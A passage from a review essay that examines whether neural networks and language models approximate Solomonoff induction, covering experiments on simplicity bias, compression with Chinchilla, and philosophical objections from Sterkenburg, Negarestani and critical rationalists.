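No one can compute the best possible result for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on the ideal's loss. They calculated it from the program that generated each sequence, after removing useless instructions. All the networks beat this limit, even though they were not given the program. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rule that uses no information about programs can also beat the limit. In BrainPhoque, the four instructions `+[.]` print 1 forever and take about 11 bits to encode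 if all seven instructions are equally likely. A rule that gives the first symbol a probability of 1/17 and every repetition 0.99 loses only about 8 bits on 256 such symbols. A stronger test would compare the networks on this data with context-tree weighting for 17 symbols, which would exploit the simple statistical patterns.

The researchers also tested whether networks trained on random programs could predict the other kinds of data. The Transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree data. The baseline predictor gave every symbol the same probability, so just learning to expect repetitions would have helped a network beat it. If generality explains the transfer, training on programs for a quite different universal machine should help about as much. If the transfer disappears, BrainPhoque's own bias must have suited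 the tests.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, by five of the same researchers, reviews what followed. One result it includes comes close to this control, and uses networks trained on a coin whose bias changes at hidden moments. The networks matched the exact Bayesian algorithm for the distribution of change points in their training data to within a total of around 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) over 256 symbols. Because they had learned the particular prior expressed in that data, they did worse than the best predictor on data with a different distribution of change points, as the exact algorithm for the first distribution also does.

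The networks also approximated the ideal only under the conditions of training. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested theirs on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The LSTMs became moderately worse and the Transformers failed badly, while exact context-tree weighting works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the way Transformers encode positions is the cause, since the networks had not been trained on positions beyond 256. They add that the Bayesian theory offers no guarantees outside the training distribution, where the network's design determines how it behaves.

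Li and Teng put a number on the choice of machine. If a network's training data come from one machine and its tests from another, and translating between the two takes up to c bits, the network's average error exceeds that of the second machine's own mixture by an amount of the order of

c + 4^c · η

where η is the network's excess log loss in training. With c = 10, the factor 4^c is already about a million, so the bound is useful only if the network fits its training data almost perfectly. They also show that a designer who cares about a rare family of tasks can reserve a fraction λ of the training data for it, which replaces the second term with one of the order of η/λ. For λ = 0.1, a small training error grows only tenfold. This is good practical advice, but it improves the network by adding a bias towards the chosen tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues likewise observe that random programs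 rarely produce the things people want to predict, and propose shifting the program distribution towards human tasks.

### Ranking a language model's guesses

In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 propose the hypotheses. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so their scores do not measure what current models can do. They took the test puzzles from Mini-ARC, which uses coloured five-by-five grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids before and after a hidden change and has to apply the same change to a new grid.

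GPT-4 received a description of the objects in each grid and proposed six possible rules in ordinary English. Barber and colleagues multiplied two numbers to score each rule:

score = simplicity × accuracy

Accuracy is the fraction of cells that the rule gets right in the example grids. Simplicity depends on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the rule's description, falling linearly from 1 for the shortest description to 0 for the longest. Each rule's predicted colour for each cell in the new grid then counts as a vote, weighted by the rule's score. For comparison, the researchers combined the same rules by Bayesian model averaging, which gave every rule the same prior and weighted it by how probable it made the examples.

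They reported three runs on two puzzles.

| Puzzle | Rules proposed | Cells correct, simplicity × accuracy | Cells correct, model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate columns shift up and down | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Objects move to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Alternate columns shift up and down | 20 | 60% | 64% |

Each grid has 25 cells, so the first result is a lead of four cells and the third a deficit of one. These differences are too small to show which method is better. Barber and colleagues emphasise that their method was more cautious when the rules were poor, and in the first run model averaging often gave probabilities near 0.9 despite getting fewer than half of the cells right. But caution increased their method's loss on the central cells of the second puzzle. It gave the correct colours probabilities of about 0.8, a log loss of 0.32 bits per cell, while model averaging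 gave them at least 0.96, a loss of no more than 0.06.

The scoring also differs greatly from Solomonoff's. A rule whose description length is halfway between the shortest and the longest keeps half of its simplicity score, whereas under 2^-|p| ten extra bits would divide its weight by 1,024. A rule that gets 80 per cent of the cells right keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy score, whereas Solomonoff's predictor eliminates a deterministic program after one wrong symbol. These two differences at least partly explain the even spread of weights that Barber and colleagues credit to the Solomonoff approach.

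The comparison changed both the prior and the measure of fit, so it cannot show whether preferring short descriptions helped. A proper control would test each prior (length-based or uniform) with each measure of fit (the accuracy score or the likelihood) on several hundred puzzles. Barber and colleagues list a test of this kind for future work, to separate accuracy from simplicity. With any of these combinations, the method could choose only among the rules that GPT-4 had proposed, and for the column puzzle none was fully correct.

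## Measurements of simplicity preference in trained neural networks

Most neural networks are trained to classify images or continue text, not to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. They often have more weights than training examples, and can even memorise examples with random labels. A vast number of weight settings therefore fit the training data perfectly but disagree about new cases. Training nevertheless tends to find settings that also work on new cases, which requires an inductive bias. Researchers have tested whether this bias resembles the 2^-K weighting of Solomonoff's prior.

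### Random weights and Boolean functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias in a system small enough to analyse closely. A network with seven binary inputs and one binary output computes a Boolean function, which can be written as 128 output bits, one for each possible input. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. A function's share of the samples estimates its prior probability, the chance that the network computes it before any training.

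The complexity measure was Lempel-Ziv compression, which cuts the list of outputs into chunks that have not occurred before and counts them. A list of 128 zeros gives far fewer chunks than a random list of the same length. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity K, roughly as 2^-K.

Functions with a probability below about one in 100 million usually do not appear in the samples, so the counts for single functions cover only about eight of the 38 orders of magnitude. Grouping functions by complexity shows more of the distribution. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so if each has a probability of about 2^-K, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. The experiment showed this nearly flat distribution, even though almost all Boolean functions are complex.

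If the preference were slightly weaker, with probabilities falling as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level of complexity would grow as 2^(0.2K). Functions of complexity 100 would then be about 65,000 times as likely, taken together, as functions of complexity 20.

### What happened when the bias was weaker

Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of networks' preference for simple functions to test whether it causes good predictions or only accompanies them. Raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 weakens the preference when the activation function, the fixed formula each unit applies to its summed input, is tanh. It makes hardly any difference with ReLU, another common activation function.

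The researchers trained both kinds of tanh network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got all 64 right, then tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. On simple targets, the strongly biased network made clearly fewer errors than the weakly biased one. Both did badly on very complex targets. In a related test with 100 training inputs, 10,000 samples from the strongly biased network included no function with a complexity above about 70, while the weakly biased network produced none below about 70.

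Even the weaker bias is strong. The researchers estimate that it makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^-39, so each of the simplest functions would still appear only about three times in 10^14 samples, and most samples would be complex functions because there are so many of them.

Training could also add its own preference for simplicity. To check this, the researchers predicted the outcome of training from the random-weight prior alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, for example, has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior predicted well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. In this system,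 the training method therefore adds little to the preference already present in the prior.

Networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs behaved similarly. Widening the spread of initial weights or adding layers made their predictions worse. This evidence is weaker because the networks were too large for the Bayesian calculation, and the researchers used another measure of complexity, based on the density of boundaries between the network's answers. The researchers also suspect that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training introduces.

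### Sterkenburg's reply

Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring the link with Solomonoff induction, noting that both approaches include every hypothesis and favour simpler ones exponentially. Sterkenburg accepts that the measured bias is interesting and possibly significant, but writes that treating it as a proxy for Solomonoff's universal prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". In his view, the experiment identifies one particular inductive bias, which happens to match a popular type of compression algorithm, and the next step is to find out which kinds of data that bias suits.

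He argues, as part of his general case, that every predictor favours simplicity according to some code. This experiment is still informative because the researchers chose Lempel-Ziv compression independently of the network's probabilities, so the two might not have matched. They also report similar results with other measures. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) had already used the number of operations in the shortest Boolean formula they could find, and how often a small change to the input changes the output.

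Agreement among several measures does not show that the network's prior follows Kolmogorov complexity. A program that translates between two programming languages can be hundreds of bits long, while each function's whole list of outputs is only 128 bits. These functions could therefore rank in quite different orders under two reasonable reference machines.

Sterkenburg is also right that the match does not give the network the ideal's guarantee of universal reliability. That guarantee covers endless sequences from any computable source, while this network has only 128 possible inputs. A larger network that predicts sequences is still a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that it never learns.

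### Small weights and short programs

Two theoretical papers from 2026 relate a network's weights to program length more directly. The first concerns weight decay, a standard technique that pushes weights towards zero during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped Transformers, which apply the same block of computation again and again with a growing memory and can therefore run any program. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ. For a function f, the smallest possible sum of the weights' absolute values, measured in units of δ, is approximately

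K(f) / log2 K(f)

and the ratio of the two quantities tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The same holds for the sum of squares in units of δ².

The proof converts a network into a program by listing the network's non-zero weights, with most of the bits specifying their positions. It converts a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. In both cases, each non-zero weight accounts for about log2 K(f) bits, so a million-bit program corresponds to about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, ignoring lower-order terms.

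Musat concludes that training with a suitably chosen weight penalty would compress data about as well as possible in the limit, if it found the best weights overall. No algorithm can always find them. If one could, the size of the smallest network would give a computable lower bound on K that grows without limit, and the proof that K is uncomputable also shows that no such bound exists.

The theorem cannot identify a natural reference machine either. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which does not affect the ratio in the limit. The result would therefore also hold for a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is shorter than "all zeros".

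The theorem also does not extend easily from networks with the smallest weights to networks with random weights. Musat draws the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from a common distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never print anything. A theorem about the network with the smallest weights is therefore not enough to establish a Solomonoff-like prior over random networks. This does not contradict the Boolean experiment, which used a network of fixed size without loops.

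### The link to singular learning theory

The second paper, *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, starts from a Bayesian model with continuous parameters, such as the weights of a network. The model's probability for the data is an average over all parameter settings, weighted by a prior. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this average behaves when many different settings give the same predictions. For n independent observations from a fixed source, the total log loss of the average exceeds that of the best single setting by about

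λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

where λ is the learning coefficient and m, its multiplicity, is a whole number. In ordinary models, λ is half the number of parameters. For a coin with one unknown bias, it is 1/2, which gives the loss of about 10 bits over a million tosses that Laplace's rule also has.

Suppose instead that a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1/2 and 1/2, and sets the probability of heads to 1/2 + ab. If the coin is fair, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2, so the loss over a million tosses is only about 6 bits, leaving constants aside. Counting parameters would give λ = 1 and a loss of about 20 bits. The loss is smaller because a large region of settings fits the fair coin well, just as a function has a high prior probability when many random weight settings produce it.

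The paper constructs a single program that approximates such a model's average for any amount of data. The program picks a region of parameter space at random, prints an observation using the region's centre, and then moves to smaller and smaller regions inside it. The regions shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability of the tth observation is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program's probability for the data stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact average. By dominance, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss exceeds the model's by at most a constant that includes the program's length.

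The bound guarantees that Solomonoff's predictor does almost as well as the Bayesian model, but not the reverse. The coin model, for example, would never learn to predict the digits of π. The theorem also concerns an average over all settings of a computable model with suitably smooth probabilities, whereas ordinary training produces just one setting.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors and tested them on data unlike their training text. The largest was Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion weights. The test data were one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

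| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with the model's size included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

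Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it was trained on text. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech.) The Wikipedia result is less surprising, because the training text included Wikipedia. Delétang and colleagues attribute the results on images and speech to the model's ability to adapt to its input without changing its weights.

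The last column adds the size of the model, since the file can't be decompressed without it. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so one gigabyte of data becomes about 140 gigabytes when the weights are included. The model's size would become negligible only with vastly more data. One can also avoid storing the weights by training the network from scratch during both compression and decompression, so that only the training program counts. This is the fairer comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, but it took too much computation for models of this size.

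The small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia text, compressed other Wikipedia text well but more than doubled the size of the images and speech, so its bias suited one kind of data. Chinchilla's bias was much broader. But good compression of text, images and speech may again reflect only statistical regularities. A better test would use data that look random but can be generated by a short program, such as the digits of π.

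### A proof that language models approximate the ideal

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* makes a stronger claim, that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's predictions approximate his predictor. The argument builds a program for any text x out of four parts:

- the model's code and weights
- the text x, compressed with the model's own predictions
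- the number of tokens to decode
- a random seed

When a universal machine runs this program, it restores x and then uses the seed to generate a continuation.

The next step is to build the code and weights into the universal machine, so they no longer count towards the program's length. Summing 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives an approximate prior, M̄(x), which cannot exceed M(x) because the sum includes only some of the programs for x. Training reduces the model's log loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises M̄(x). Dividing M̄(xa) by M̄(x) gives the model's probability for the token a, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token and so cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

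The construction works because the designer can choose the reference machine after training the model. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each adds more than a trillion bits to the machine, and the invariance theorem allows complexities measured on this machine and on an ordinary one to differ by a constant of that size. The same steps would work for Laplace's rule or any other computable predictor, as one would expect from Sterkenburg's objection to the word "approximation".

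The proof also has a gap between its two halves, because M̄ can be below M without approximating M's predictions well. Suppose that M gives x0 and x1 a probability of 0.010 each, while M̄ gives them 0.009 and 0.001. Both values of M̄ are below M's, but M̄ predicts a 0 with probability 0.9 and M with probability 0.5. The paper treats the two predictions as approximately equal without bounding the difference.

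The paper then uses the theory to choose examples for a prompt. Solomonoff's theorem limits the predictor's total error, so the paper argues that a model should adapt fastest to examples it currently predicts badly. In the experiment, four language models with 3 to 8 billion weights were each given ten worked examples and then classified text messages as spam or not, sentences by emotion and news articles by topic. In all twelve comparisons, accuracy was higher with examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability than with examples whose correct label it had given a high one. The gain ranged from 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points, with a median of about 2.

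This may be useful advice, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because anyone who thinks that easy examples teach a model little would predict the same result. The experiment did not include randomly chosen examples, so it cannot show whether hard examples helped or easy ones were unusually poor. Solomonoff's theorem also assumes that the data come from the source being predicted, and selecting the hardest examples breaks that assumption.

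### Short programs or cheap representations

A network might be biased towards functions with short programs, or towards functions that its own architecture can represent easily. These are often the same functions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tests a prediction that follows from either bias. It treats learning as a search for the rule that minimises the combined length of the rule and the data encoded with it.

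The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour was an easier, less reliable clue, and small watermarks gave a more complicated one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per image to encode the labels, the shape rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1 extra, and a rule that also uses the watermarks takes 5,100 bits and needs none. The colour rule then gives the shortest total for up to 2,500 images, the shape rule from there to 40,000, and the watermark rule beyond that.

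Marty and colleagues report that real networks changed which features they used as the amount of data grew, as their theory predicted. This result supports the idea that networks trade complexity against accuracy. But they define the length of a rule relative to the learner, and acknowledge that a learning algorithm can have any amount of prior knowledge built in, so the result does not show that complexity, for a network, means program length.

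Separating the two requires functions that have short programs but are hard for the network to represent. One candidate is parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. Its program is a short loop that flips a single bit. Yet with seven inputs, listing the input combinations that give 1 takes 64 entries, none of which can be merged, and changing any one input changes the output. If random networks produced parity much less often than other functions with equally short programs, program length could not be what determines how often a function appears. However, seven inputs are too few for a convincing test, because the choice of programming language could account for the difference.

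A larger test could scramble the inputs. A function of 20 binary inputs has about a million output bits. If a reversible formula with a 300-bit program scrambles each 20-bit input before the function is applied, the scrambled function's program is at most about 300 bits longer than the original's. The Solomonoff predictor's total log loss over all the outputs would therefore rise by at most about 300 bits, plus a constant. An experimenter could train one network on the original function and another on the scrambled one, and add up each network's log loss on every new example before training on it. An increase of a few hundred bits from the original to the scrambled function would support a preference for short programs. An increase of hundreds of thousands would suggest that the network had relied on a form of the problem that suited its architecture.

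The formula should start weak and become stronger in stages, because a strong cipher would prevent any fast learner from learning, whatever its bias. It must also do more than reorder the inputs. A fully connected network with independent random weights treats all its inputs alike, so a fixed reordering does not change its prior. Applying the same reordering to every image would, however, separate the neighbouring pixels that a convolutional network relies on combining. The reordering adds the same number of bits to the program in both cases, so any difference in how much the two networks' performance drops must come from their architectures.

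## Philosophical arguments over whether this is induction at all

Researchers can measure a learner's bias by experimenting on trained networks, but this does not settle whether predicting from a bias counts as induction. Philosophers have raised objections to calling it induction that would apply even to a machine that had unlimited time and computed M exactly.

### Hume's dilemma applied to a prior

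In the three-program example, observing ten zeros changes the odds of "all zeros" against the fair coin from 1:4 to 256:1. The odds of "all zeros" against "ten zeros, then ones" stay at 16:1, because both programs predict the same ten zeros. These odds depend only on the programs' lengths, even though the two programs disagree most sharply about the eleventh bit.

Hume's dilemma applies to those description lengths. The 0.94 probability of another zero follows from them by arithmetic, but a forecaster who relies on it must also assume that the lengths suit the source. Logic cannot establish this assumption, because a source can switch to ones after ten zeros without contradiction. Appealing to past success with the lengths would be circular, because that success is evidence about the eleventh bit only if the future resembles the past.

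In his Glass Bead essay, Negarestani states the problem as a demand for an inference that preserves truth and also adds content. Deduction preserves truth because its conclusion contains nothing beyond the premises, but an inference that adds content can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. He argues that claiming only that the conclusion is probable does not help. If "probable" means "frequent so far", the forecaster must assume that the frequencies will continue. If it means something else, the forecaster must explain why anyone should expect the more probable outcome.

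Negarestani also retells an imaginary conversation between Hume and Carnap, written by the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller. Carnap says that a procedure is rational if it is more likely to succeed in the long run. Hume replies that this merely applies Carnap's own concept of rationality, and that there are infinitely many other ways to define confirmation. A defender of Solomonoff who cites the convergence theorem faces the same objection, since the theorem guarantees long-run success only if the source is computable.

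The problem also affects the record of past observations. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who remember a past that never happened. Negarestani uses this against purely inductive agents, which in his view take their records for granted. Solomonoff's predictor can partly address the objection if the sequence x consists of what the agent's memory contains now, because a program that writes false memories is then one hypothesis among others. Such a program would be very long, since it would have to list the memories one by one unless it simulated the missing history anyway. The prior therefore favours a real past, but only because it favours short programs, which is part of what the critics dispute.

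Rathmanner and Hutter expand on an earlier paper that they say argued that Solomonoff induction "essentially solves the induction problem". Elsewhere they claim only that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Hume asked for a justification of induction, which even a perfectly precise rule can lack.

Their comparison with deduction suggests a better reply. A mathematician derives theorems from axioms by fixed rules of inference, and a Bayesian derives new probabilities from a prior by Bayes's rule. An ordinary prior corresponds to the axioms of a particular subject, and Solomonoff's prior corresponds to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, in which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics. A proof in set theory is real deduction even though someone chose the axioms, and by the same standard, calculating 0.94 from a prior is real inference. The comparison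 fails when someone acts on the result, because a forecaster who bets on an eleventh zero needs the forecast to fit the world, whereas a mathematician can present a theorem as a claim about what follows from the axioms.

Most Bayesians accept this limit. Their position, which Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. It requires coherent probabilities and updating by Bayes's rule, but places no constraint on the prior. A prior then justifies a forecast only conditionally, as axioms justify a theorem. Sterkenburg notes that the view has critics, including de Canson, who doubts that a conditional justification succeeds. If the view is right, the Solomonoff predictor performs induction as much as any other Bayesian method, but its advocates must give up the claim to have answered Hume.

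### The circular argument for Occam's razor

An advocate might try to justify the prior by pointing to the reliability of the predictor. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs an argument of this kind, which he finds suggested in many writings, including the standard textbook by Li and Vitányi:

1. Solomonoff predictors are the ones that favour simple sequences, meaning sequences with short descriptions.
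2. Solomonoff predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that favour simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

The argument's conclusion seems substantial, because favouring short descriptions and converging to the truth look like quite different properties. If it worked, it would support Occam's razor without assuming that the world is simple.

Sterkenburg's objection uses Wood and colleagues' proof that the Solomonoff priors are exactly the mixtures of all lower semicomputable semimeasures with lower semicomputable weights. He treats this result as a representation theorem, a proof that two different-looking definitions describe the same objects. In a famous example from 1937, de Finetti proved that predictors that ignore the order of the data are exactly the mixtures of sources that produce each symbol independently with a fixed probability. Anyone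 who ignores the order therefore in effect assumes such a source.

In the same way, a Solomonoff predictor assumes a lower semicomputable source, because it gives positive weight to every such source and to no others. Premise 1 amounts to this assumption, and "essentially every case" in premise 2 means every case in which the source is lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg concludes that "we got out what we put in", since the argument then shows that predictors which assume a lower semicomputable source are reliable if the source is lower semicomputable.

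The same holds for any Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses, because the proof of reliability uses only dominance. Someone could assign random weights to a thousand weather models and have a reliable predictor, provided that one of the models was true and had a positive weight.

A more general version of the theorem, which Sterkenburg published in 2017, separates dominance from brevity even more clearly. The coin tosses on the machine's input tape need not be fair. If each input bit is a one with probability 2/3, a program of nine ones has a weight of (2/3)^9, or about 0.026, and a program of five zeros has a weight of (1/3)^5, or about 0.004, so the longer program has more weight. Yet the class of predictors given by all suitable universal machines is exactly the same as with fair tosses. One can therefore describe every Solomonoff predictor without weighting programs by their length.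 Reliability does not require this form of simplicity preference either, since, as Sterkenburg points out in *Universal Prediction*, some semimeasures are equally reliable although they are not the Solomonoff prior of any machine.

Every prior over infinitely many hypotheses favours simplicity in a weak sense. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.01 or above. All sufficiently long programs must therefore have less weight than any given short one. But this is true in every programming language, including one in which "ten zeros, then ones" is shorter than "all zeros", so it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other.

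Sterkenburg considers a reply based on the statistician Sandy Zabell's remark that all mathematics is in a sense tautologous, but can translate an assumption into another that people find easier to accept. An advocate could therefore argue that a lower semicomputable source is simple in some natural sense. Sterkenburg doubts this because a suitable choice of machine can make any finite sequence simple, so the notion could apply only to infinite sequences. For those, "simple" would mean little more than that some lower semicomputable hypothesis fits in the long run, which is the original assumption.

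### Optimality without assumptions about nature

An advocate can also drop the assumption about the source and appeal to optimality, since the bound on the predictor's loss relative to its rivals holds on every sequence. Sterkenburg connects this defence with Reichenbach's pragmatic approach and Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction. Meta-induction applies induction to prediction methods, giving more weight to those that have succeeded so far. It draws on mathematical results about combining several forecasters' predictions.

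Two forecasters are enough to test the idea. One gives a probability of 0.9 to a repeat of the last bit, the other gives 0.9 to a change, and both give 1/2 for the first bit. A mixture that starts with equal weights loses at most one bit more than the better of the two on any sequence. It gives a probability of almost exactly 0.9 to another zero after ten zeros, and to a one after 1010101010. The guarantee holds whether or not nature is uniform or computable, and a program can easily calculate the mixture.

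However, the guarantee covers total loss, not the next prediction. If 101010101 follows the ten zeros, the mixture guesses wrong nine times in a row, because the first forecaster's good record outweighs the second's until the end. By then the mixture and each forecaster have all lost about 32 bits in total, so the guarantee holds. Such optimality can be a reason to use a method when nothing better is available, but it is not a reason to believe the method's next forecast. Reichenbach's defence of induction was pragmatic in the same way.

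The guarantee also depends on which predictors are in the pool. A forecaster outside the pool who recognised a pattern such as 001001001… could beat the mixture by an unlimited margin. Whoever selects the pool therefore makes the inductive assumption that one of its members will do well. Solomonoff's construction avoids this selection by including every computable predictor, but Putnam's diagonal proof shows that the resulting mixture is incomputable. Even a machine that could run the mixture would not rescue the defence, because rivals could use the same machine and some of them would be outside the pool.

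Sterkenburg has changed his verdict. In 2016 he thought the theory was most interesting when read as a claim about optimality, with the predictor representing "the best we can do". At that time he counted a predictor as a possible method if a program could approach its probabilities from below. The Solomonoff predictor fails even that standard, and in his 2026 chapter he concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

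### Simplicity, concepts and Gödel

Negarestani disputes the idea that general intelligence consists of compression. In the Glass Bead essay, he accepts simplicity as a practical tool but argues that using it requires knowledge of the context. When two theories are incompatible, the false one can be simpler in some contexts, and it may allow questions that make no sense under the other. He argues that an agent that can only compress lacks the concepts it needs to decide when simplicity should count. He would instead define intelligence by the selective use of compression.

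His premise about false theories is sound. A builder can use the simpler theory that the ground is flat, but a ship's navigator cannot, so a rule of always adopting the simpler theory would fail. But the Solomonoff predictor keeps both theories and weighs them by fit as well as simplicity. If the data contain only a builder's measurements, the flat theory fits as well as the curved one and keeps its advantage. A few weeks of ships' positions would eliminate the flat theory. The predictor needs no separate judgement about context if the data reflect the context.

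The objection has more force before any data arrive, when someone has to decide what counts as an observation, how to encode it and which machine measures program length. Goodman's grue example suggests that no purely formal rule can make these decisions. But this does not show that an agent that compresses data must lack concepts. A program may have to represent ships in some way to compress reports about them very well, and Negarestani's premise does not rule out that such a representation is a concept.

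Negarestani also adopts and extends Sterkenburg's circularity argument. He writes that an advocate would need a further inductive argument to show which notion of simplicity is preferable, then another to support that one, potentially without end. This extension assumes that every inductive assumption needs a supporting argument, which most Bayesians deny.

Negarestani's use of Gödel's incompleteness theorems is more doubtful. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has sentences that it can neither prove nor disprove, and that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. In *Representation and Reality*, Putnam used these theorems against computational accounts of the mind. Jeff Buechner objected that Putnam's argument was too general, so Negarestani limits it to agents that use only induction. He argues that such an agent can never establish the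 truth of its own unprovable sentences and therefore cannot know what kind of model it inhabits, which makes the description of that model "indeterminate and hence arbitrary".

But Gödel's theorems concern proof, while an inductive agent deals in probabilities. The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, assigns probabilities to sentences that it can never prove. The theorems are also not specific to induction. Negarestani suggests that an agent could avoid the problem by combining induction with deduction and abduction (reasoning to an explanation), but the theorems would also apply to a program that carried out this combination. In their usual form, they cover only systems whose provable sentences a program can list, so they do not apply directly to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which is incomputable. Putnam's diagonal proof, which Negarestani also cites, already establishes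 a limit on computable predictors without using Gödel's theorems.

### Conjecture and criticism

Popper's followers, known as critical rationalists, deny that knowledge needs induction. They start from a logical asymmetry, which Masrani sets out in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*. "All swans are white" entails that each swan we observe will be white, but no number of white swans entails the general law, while one black swan entails that it is false. On this view, Hume showed only that observations cannot entail a law, and people can still guess laws and try to refute them. Miller, in *Machine Guessing I*, argues that the rationality of science lies entirely in this deductive criticism, and concludes that machine learning sheds little light on the problem of induction.

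Popper also denied that favourable observations make a law more probable. This seems to conflict with the three-program example, where the share of "all zeros" rises from 0.20 to 0.94. Popper and Miller answered such figures by splitting a hypothesis h into "h or e" and "h or not e", where e is the evidence. The evidence entails "h or e", so they took "h or not e" to be the part that goes beyond the evidence. Learning e can never raise the probability of that part, which in the example falls from 0.987 to 0.938. But a forecaster wants to know the probability that the eleventh bit is a zero, and that rises from 0.59 to 0.94.

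Refutation alone gives no forecast in this example, because the ten zeros refute neither "all zeros" nor "ten zeros, then ones", and these theories predict different next bits. Nielson and Elton hold that if only one theory survives, that is reason enough to adopt it, but here two survive. A critical rationalist can prefer the one that explains more or has withstood more criticism, but when the evidence is the same for both, that preference acts as a prior.

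Campbell's theory that all knowledge comes from variation and selection, which later writers named universal Darwinism, raises the same issue. In Nielson and Elton's version, the candidate solutions need not be random or inherit anything from earlier ones. Campbell's example is a paramecium, a single-celled organism. When something blocks its path, it tries other directions until it finds an open one, then keeps going that way until something blocks it again. This works if obstacles mostly stay where they are. If they moved at random every second, a direction that was just open would be no better than any other. Keeping what has worked is therefore itself a learning rule, with a bias that suits only some environments.

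The order in which hypotheses are proposed is also a bias. Putnam's method, which predicts with the first unrefuted hypothesis on a list, turns conjecture and refutation into a program. After ten zeros, it predicts a zero if "all zeros" comes first on the list, and a one if "ten zeros, then ones" does. A critical rationalist can reply that the origin of a conjecture does not matter, because criticism will eventually eliminate the bad ones. Advocates of Solomonoff's prior make a similar argument about a bad choice of reference machine, but neither argument helps to predict the next bit.

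### Can machines produce new knowledge?

Some critical rationalists also make a testable claim about machines. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, argue that current AI is an instrument that cannot formulate new theories or explanations by itself. They follow the physicist David Deutsch, who calls people "universal explainers" and thinks general artificial intelligence will need a philosophical breakthrough about how people create explanations. They argue that generative models learn to produce samples that resemble their training data, whereas Einstein's general relativity had elements completely unlike the theory before it.

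Nielson and Elton, also influenced by Popper, use "knowledge-creation" much more broadly, for any process that improves solutions by comparing them and keeping the better ones, so even an ordinary search program qualifies.

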